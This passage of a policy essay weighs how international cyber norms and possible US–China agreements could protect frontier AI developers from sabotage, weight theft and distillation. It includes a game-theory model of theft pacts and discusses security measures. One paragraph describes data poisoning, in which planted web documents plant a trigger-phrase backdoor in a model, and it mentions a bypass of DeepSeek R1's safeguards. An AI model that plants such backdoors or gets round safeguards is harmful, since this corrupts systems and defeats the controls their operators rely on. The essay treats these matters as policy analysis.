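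If the United States designated its AI developers as critical infrastructure, a foreign state that wiped a developer's servers would from then on, at least on paper, be damaging critical infrastructure. An accuser would only need to show that the other conditions of norm 13(f) were met. Stopping a service that millions of customers use would also fit the norm fairly easily. Slowing a training run would be harder to fit, because the public does not yet use the unfinished model. In that case, an accuser would do better to argue that the operation had damaged the hardware or corrupted the weights.

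Copying the weights would still not breach 13(f), which covers only damage and impairment.

The other two infrastructure norms would help somewhat more against theft, since neither requires damage. Under 13(g), the American government would be expected to protect developers from spies, and under 13(h) it could ask another state to curb intrusions from that state's territory. At present, a foreign government can answer that an AI company is an ordinary business outside the norm. It would no longer be able to give that answer, but it could still ignore the request.

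Designation in other countries also matters, because developers rent computers around the world. A copy of an American model running in a British data centre is inside designated infrastructure, even though its developer isn't designated in the United States. An attacker who shut down that data centre would damage Britain's critical infrastructure, and Britain would have the clearest complaint.

A secret list such as China's is less useful for gaining protection under norm 13(f). The norm concerns intentional damage to critical infrastructure, and a state that attacked an undisclosed target could plausibly say it did not know the target was critical. A government that wants the norm to protect its AI developers has good reason to announce that it has designated them as critical infrastructure, as Johnson did for elections.

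Even a public designation would not persuade every rival that a developer is a civilian target. To show how vital AI has become, ARI cites press reports that American forces used AI tools to select targets in Iran. A rival could cite the same reports to show that the developers are military suppliers. Norm 13(f) has no exception for such companies in peacetime, but military suppliers can be lawful targets in war. The ICRC warned the July plenary that technology companies that serve both armed forces and civilians expose their infrastructure to "real risks".

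## Could a rule protect frontier AI developers from spying?

Designating AI developers as critical infrastructure would extend norm 13(f) to sabotage against them, but not to the copying of their model weights. Protection from theft would need another rule, and no state appears to have publicly proposed one that names frontier AI developers. China came closest in July 2026, when it apparently asked the Global Mechanism for a norm against stealing key data from critical infrastructure.

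The other ideas come from outside government. ARI wants the United States to designate AI at home. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks Washington and Beijing could define red lines around several dangers, including "model theft", according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Researchers from RAND, an American research institute, the security company Irregular and several other organisations want Washington to work out in advance how it would respond if a state stole or sabotaged American AI. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, write that the American government has made no clear commitment to protect frontier systems in private hands, so adversaries may reasonably think the risk of stealing them acceptable. Their plan is a policy of deterrence by one state and does not need anyone else's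 agreement. (Irregular sells security services to AI developers and could profit from some of the paper's other recommendations.)

The table compares six possible rules:

- norm 13(f) as it stands, once governments have designated their AI developers as critical infrastructure;
- a new norm copied from 13(k), under which states should not conduct or knowingly support activity to harm the information systems of authorised AI developers;
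- a norm against stealing key data from critical infrastructure, along the lines of China's proposal, again with developers designated;
- the commercial-theft pledge of 2015, with model weights added by name and the test of intent unchanged;
- a promise between the United States and China not to sabotage each other's developers;
- a duty on each state to make its own developers secure.

| Act against a developer | 13(f), developers designated | Rule copied from 13(k) | Ban on stealing key data | Pledge naming weights | US–China ban on sabotage | Duty to secure one's own developers |
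|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a data centre | Forbidden if unlawful | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden | Makes it harder |
| Corrupting a training run | Probably forbidden if unlawful | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden, but hard to detect | Makes it harder, less so through public data |
| Prepositioning | Not until someone uses the access | Arguably forbidden | Only if the intruder takes key data | Not covered | Only if the text includes it | Makes it harder |
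| Copying weights | Not covered | Disputed | Forbidden | Forbidden only if meant to help companies | Not covered | Makes it harder |
| Copying research | Not covered | Probably not covered | Forbidden if it counts as key data | Forbidden only if meant to help companies | Not covered | Makes it somewhat harder |
| Distillation through a public service | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Makes it somewhat harder |

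### Rules against sabotage

A state that deliberately knocked a designated data centre offline would breach 13(f) if the operation also broke international law. Most governments with a published position would probably see a violation of sovereignty, since the harm is plain. Britain, which does not treat sovereignty as a separate rule, would have to rely on another rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention. Corrupting a training run probably fits 13(f) too, because the attacker damages the model, even if the public does not use it yet.

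An attacker can corrupt a model without breaking into anything. Developers train on text from the public internet, so a state could plant harmful examples there. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to corrupt a model with 13 billion parameters. Larger models did not need more. The effect was modest, since the planted text only taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Mahmood also cites a researcher who got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, at almost no cost, by changing text on the open internet. A state that deliberately did the same would arguably breach 13(f), but proving who wrote the text and why would be very difficult. Mahmood says China might in future use cruder attacks, such as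 deleting a developer's saved training files or taking its data centres offline.

As in the Volt Typhoon case, prepositioning in a developer's network falls outside norm 13(f) until somebody uses the access to cause damage or impairment. Copying weights or research causes neither. Distillation does not either, unless it involves so many queries that the service slows for other customers.

A rule copied from 13(k) would do more against sabotage, because 13(k) has no condition about international law. An accuser would need to show only that a state had acted to harm an authorised developer's systems, for example by disabling a data centre or corrupting a training run. An intruder who hides in a network to disable it later is arguably also acting "to harm" it, but the accuser would have to prove that purpose.

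Copying weights would raise the same dispute as spying on a response team. The developer could argue that the weights are the most important part of its system and that a secret copy destroys much of their value. This argument is weaker for research notes, which are not part of any running system. It fails for distillation, because the service is answering questions, as it does for paying customers.

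The larger difficulty is the other half of 13(k), which says a state should not use its own response teams for malicious activity abroad. An equivalent rule for AI developers would bar a government from using a protected developer's models against other states. The NSA has already tested Anthropic's Mythos, and it would not want to give up the option of using such a model. Without this restriction, other states would have to refrain from spying on companies that might be helping to attack them. A government could promise to keep its military work on separate computers with separate staff, but outsiders could not check this.

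A promise between the United States and China would be easier to negotiate, if only because no other government could block it. The two could promise not to disable each other's AI data centres or corrupt each other's models, and leave out copying and distillation. Their intelligence services could keep spying as they do now, which makes the promise much easier to accept. It would not bind Russia, North Korea or anyone else who might want to slow both countries down.

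The negotiators would have to decide whether to ban prepositioning too. If they didn't, each side could keep the ability to wipe the other's servers at any moment and still comply. But a ban could lead to an accusation whenever a spy was found in a developer's training computers, because access that lets an intruder copy weights often lets it alter them too.

### Rules against theft

A norm against stealing key data would forbid copying a developer's model weights, provided the developer counted as critical infrastructure. Weights would almost certainly count as key data. Some research, such as the recipe for a new training method, probably would too, but an engineer's notes on a public conference would not.

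Such a norm would not cover disabling a data centre or corrupting a training run, which is why China appears to have proposed a ban on damage alongside it. Intruders who are prepositioning usually collect passwords and network maps, so they could breach the norm if those counted as key data. Distillation probably falls outside the norm, because the customer receives only the answers that the developer chose to provide, and the weights never leave the developer's computers.

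This norm would appeal to developers because it would apply whatever the thief's purpose. A state would breach it by copying weights for its army as much as by copying them for a company. But the norm would protect key data in every critical sector, so to protect OpenAI and Anthropic the United States would have to stop copying files from Chinese telephone companies and ministries' data centres. China would have to give up operations like Salt Typhoon. I doubt that either would accept this.

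Adding model weights to the commercial-theft pledge would mainly settle whether they count as intellectual property, since the 2015 text already covers trade secrets and confidential business information. The pledge would still depend on intent, so a state could copy weights for its armed forces without breaking it. It also would not cover sabotage or prepositioning, which are not theft.

The test is no easier to apply to AI than to jet engines. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets in 2022 and 2023. According to Mahmood, Ding meant to pass them to Chinese companies and to China's national AI programme. If a government had been behind the theft, it could have said the theft was for the national programme. It could also have denied that the theft was "cyber-enabled", because Ding was an employee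 who already had access to the files.

The two governments could instead drop the test of intent for model weights and keep it for everything else. That would be the clearest rule against weight theft, because the victim would only have to show who took the files. But the drafters would have to explain why an intelligence service may copy a rival's fighter designs for military reasons but not its AI models.

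### Whether distillation is theft

American officials have said much more in public about distillation than about stolen weights. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Nobody copied any weights, and the trained model did not acquire all of o1's abilities.

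In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups of doing this on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies said the companies sent requests by several routes to gain unauthorised access, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears".

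The developers' own evidence is more specific. According to Mahmood, Anthropic says it found more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in the accusation, but it can also see account data that outsiders can't.

Even if all of this is true, the accusation does not fit the commercial-theft pledge well, because the pledge covers only theft of intellectual property. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competitors, but breaking a company's terms is not obviously theft. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the American agencies describe distillation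 as a legitimate and useful research technique but object to how the Chinese companies use it.

The pledge also covers only theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports. The agencies said only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of support. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not tell companies to distil American models. The intent to help companies, which is hard to prove in other cases, would be easy to prove here.

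American officials have partly accepted this distinction. In July 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions over covert, large-scale campaigns "that cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to one of Reuters' sources. A shared definition might therefore be useful to both sides. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that an earlier American plan would frighten Chinese AI companies.

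It is also unclear how much a rule would achieve. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China is closing the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Mahmood argues that the steady lag of a few months between the best American and Chinese models points to a cycle of copying. But one would also expect a steady lag if Chinese developers read the same papers and had fewer chips.

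### What makes weights different

A rival can learn from a stolen document what somebody else knows or plans, but stolen weights are a working system. A company that steals the drawings of a jet engine still needs the alloys, machine tools and engineers to build it, which can take years. A thief with enough chips can have a copied model running within days and avoid the cost of training, which Mahmood puts at up to $400 million for a single large run in 2024 and more for the largest models since.

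A stolen copy can also pass to others. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and the company decided not to release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July that the American government still restricted a later version, Mythos 5, to approved American users. If a foreign service stole such a model, the effect of these precautions would depend on how well the service guarded its copy. A criminal group that obtained the copy could remove the remaining safeguards and look for flaws in the software of hospitals and banks in every country, including the one that stole the model.

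A stolen model might be published, but this danger can be overstated. An intelligence service that has stolen a rival's best model has good reasons to keep it secret, because publishing it would reveal the theft and give everyone else the model. Publication is more likely if the service gives the model to a company. Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models, and a company that had used a stolen model to improve its own might publish the result.

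Stolen weights also lose value quickly. Earlier in 2026 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). If that was right, Chinese developers would have caught up with a copied American model within months, so a thief would have to keep stealing to stay level with the frontier.

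### The case for treating weight theft as ordinary spying

The argument that spying can make relations more stable also applies to some intelligence about AI. If a new model can find flaws in a country's power grid, that country's government will want to know before someone uses it. Testing a stolen copy would be the most reliable way to find out, but a rule against copying weights would forbid it.

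Governments already use official AI talks to gather information about each other. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, told Axios that China used the AI meetings of the Biden years mainly to learn about the United States. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials recommended the new talks in July 2026 partly because they offer insight into China's advances. Officials who value that information would probably also want what their spies could add.

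AI developers also serve armed forces, which makes them look less like hospitals and more like aircraft manufacturers, whose military designs the 2015 pledge never protected. The same model can write advertisements and help to plan air strikes. A rule could protect only the models that a developer keeps away from military customers, but it would protect little, because developers sell much the same models to military and civilian customers.

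Finally, weight theft is hard to detect, because the thief can run the copy on a closed network where no outsider will see it. Gekker and colleagues think the American government can usually trace major cyber operations to their source, but finds it harder to prove the source to the public. Mahmood cites unnamed insiders at American companies who believe that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. This is hearsay, and nobody has published evidence of such a theft. But the absence of public cases is not very reassuring, because a successful thief would leave no public trace.

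I think the best reason for treating weights differently from ordinary secrets is that copies can be passed to others, which endangers the thief as well as the victim. A weaker reason is that stealing weights transfers a working capability. This makes theft more harmful to the victim but also more attractive to the thief, and a pact can hold only if the harm is sufficiently larger than the gain.

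### A leader and a follower

The repeated game used earlier for a general ban on spying can show how much this matters. Suppose a leader and a follower in AI consider a pact not to copy each other's weights. Each year, the follower gains 8 by copying the leader's weights and loses 2 when the leader copies the follower's. The leader gains 2 from copying and loses 10 from being copied. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever one side has much more to steal.) If both spy, the follower nets 6 and the leader nets −8, so only the leader wants a pact.

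The leader would have to make a concession every year for as long as the pact lasts. If a payoff next year is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff this year, the smallest concession that keeps the follower from cheating and the largest that is still worthwhile for the leader are as follows.

| Situation | Follower needs at least | Leader can pay at most | Is a bargain possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
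| Victims notice every breach | 6.9 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Victims notice half of all breaches | 7.8 | 7.6 | No, narrowly |
| Victims notice one breach in ten | 14.9 | 5.8 | No |
| Half noticed, and better locks cost the follower 4 more a year | 2.9 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Half noticed, and every theft costs each side 2 through leaks to criminals | 3.3 | 12 | Yes |

If the follower believed that any stolen copy might reach criminals who would attack the follower too, its gain from stealing would fall from 8 to 6, and its loss from being robbed would rise from 2 to 4. A bargain would then be possible even if victims noticed only one breach in ten, because the follower would need 8.7 and the leader could still offer up to 12. But this works only if the follower doubts that it could keep the copy secure, and intelligence services tend to trust their own security.

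The most obvious concession is access to advanced chips, which China wants and the United States restricts. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that Washington should not consider trading chips for Chinese concessions in talks about AI risk. Washington has in fact tightened its restrictions, with new rules on 16 November 2026 limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The alternative to a concession is a threat. In the game, a sanction that reduced the follower's payoff by 2 a year for as long as the pact stayed broken would lower its price by 2, which would be enough for a bargain when victims notice half of all breaches.

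A ban on sabotage can hold without a payment if breaches are visible. Suppose the follower gains 3 by sabotaging the leader and loses 5 when the leader sabotages it, while the leader gains 2 and loses 6. The follower's loss is fairly large because it has fewer computers to fall back on. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese entities together own a fifth of the AI computing power that Google owns. If victims notice eight attacks in ten, both states do better by keeping to the ban, because the follower's loss has to be only 3.4 and it is 5.

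If victims notice only one attack in ten, the follower's loss would have to be at least 6.3, and it would cheat unless the leader paid it between about 1.3 and 1.8 a year. Victims would easily notice a disabled data centre, but they might never discover that planted text had corrupted a model. A pact against sabotage would therefore be much stronger for data centres than for training runs, even if its terms treated them alike.

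These positions may also change. In August 2026 Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, said he would not be surprised if Chinese models started to dominate the frontier by the end of that year or the next. As the gap closes, the follower gains less from copying and the leader loses less, so a pact becomes easier to reach but also matters less. If China took the lead, American agencies would have the stronger motive to steal.

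### Model theft in the US–China talks

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say the result was poor partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

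Triolo proposes a "crisis management mechanism" that would cover model theft as well as AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is too much to hope for in the next phase. They want technical experts from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without concessions from either side. The experts would consider red lines only once they had restored some trust.

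States probably won't agree on a red line against model theft in the near future, because China would have to discuss an accusation it denies and the United States would have to discuss its own spying on Chinese developers. At separate talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitments.

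Trump and Xi announced the new dialogue at their summit in Washington in September 2026. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. The passages from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and announce a channel for reporting incidents, but neither mentions theft or espionage.

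Bessent gave more detail on the agenda on 10 November, in remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He again did not list model theft among the subjects.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree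 on human control of military SI*. News reports up to late November do not mention a separate session of the dialogue.

The incident channel could help somewhat against theft even without a rule. If criminals stole an American model and prepared to use it, Washington could warn Beijing without accusing anyone in the Chinese government. But neither announcement defines an AI incident, and a state whose own intelligence service had stolen the model would have little reason to answer truthfully.

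### Locks that do not ask who is breaking in

Bessent's phrase about non-state actors suggests a way for the two governments to reduce theft without discussing espionage. If each accepts a duty to keep its most dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, it has to make its developers protect the weights. That protection also stops some foreign spies, and neither government has to admit that it spies or promise to stop.

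Most security measures do not depend on who the intruder is. The weights of a large model take up so much storage that copying them takes time, and in 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A terrorist and an intelligence officer using the same stolen password would face the same limit, and an unusually long transfer gives the company a chance to notice either one. Keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access also helps against both.

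In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unknown software flaws to bribing employees. They sorted attackers into five groups by ability, starting with amateurs, and defined a security level to match each group. The third group includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The fourth covers the ordinary operations of leading state services, and the fifth covers those states' highest-priority operations.

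A developer that could stop the middle group would therefore stop much industrial espionage, as well as state hackers who relied on common methods, but probably not a determined intelligence service. Anthropic drew a similar line in its 2025 safety policy. The security standard for its more dangerous models was meant to withstand terrorists, criminal groups and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. RAND's researchers thought that protection against the most capable states would take years and require help from national security agencies.

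Partial protection still helps, because an intelligence service that has to recruit an employee or use a rare software flaw spends more on each theft and risks more if it fails. In the game, the locks that cost the follower 4 more a year reduce theft by themselves and lower the price of a later pact from 7.8 to 2.9. If victims notice only one breach in ten, the locks still make stealing less worthwhile, but they do not make a pact possible.

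A duty to secure is also easier to keep than a promise not to steal. A state gains from protecting its own developers whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to check whether the rival is complying. Governments may still need the duty, because companies left alone tend to spend too little on security. Mahmood argues that much of the harm from a theft falls on the country's security rather than on the developer. A duty would also give other states grounds to complain about careless security before a stolen model harms them. Under norm 13(g), states should already protect their critical infrastructure, so a government that designated its developers as critical infrastructure would have accepted a general version of the duty.

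Security measures would help more against some acts than others. Those that protect weights also make it harder to plant access for a later attack, alter training code or shut down a data centre through its network, although an attacker could still cut the centre's power supply. They do little against poisoned public text, which developers must find by checking their data. Research is harder to protect than weights because employees know much of it and a new employer can hire them. Gekker and colleagues report that the experts they consulted support government vetting of staff with access to sensitive systems. Such vetting could easily become a reason to distrust Chinese-born researchers in general, many of whom the developers depend on.

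A developer can limit distillation by checking who its customers are, closing fake accounts and capping how much each customer may ask. These measures also inconvenience honest customers. Because the developer sells its model's answers, a duty to stop distillation completely would require it to close its public service.

The governments would have to be careful about what they told each other, because a detailed description of how a developer guards its weights would help a thief. Each intelligence service would also prefer its rival's defences to stay weak. The governments could exchange general standards and test results while keeping specific defences secret. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest something close to this. Their list of subjects for the technical talks includes techniques for keeping models in safe environments and making them harder to attack.

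China's open models are a bigger obstacle. Keeping weights from terrorists makes no sense for a model that anyone can download, and MacCarthy and Schonander advise against using the talks to press China to restrict its open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, the Chinese contributor Qi Haotian supports cooperation against misuse but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. A duty that both governments could accept would probably cover only models that developers keep private. Most of the best of these belong to American companies, so the duty would fall mainly on the United States.
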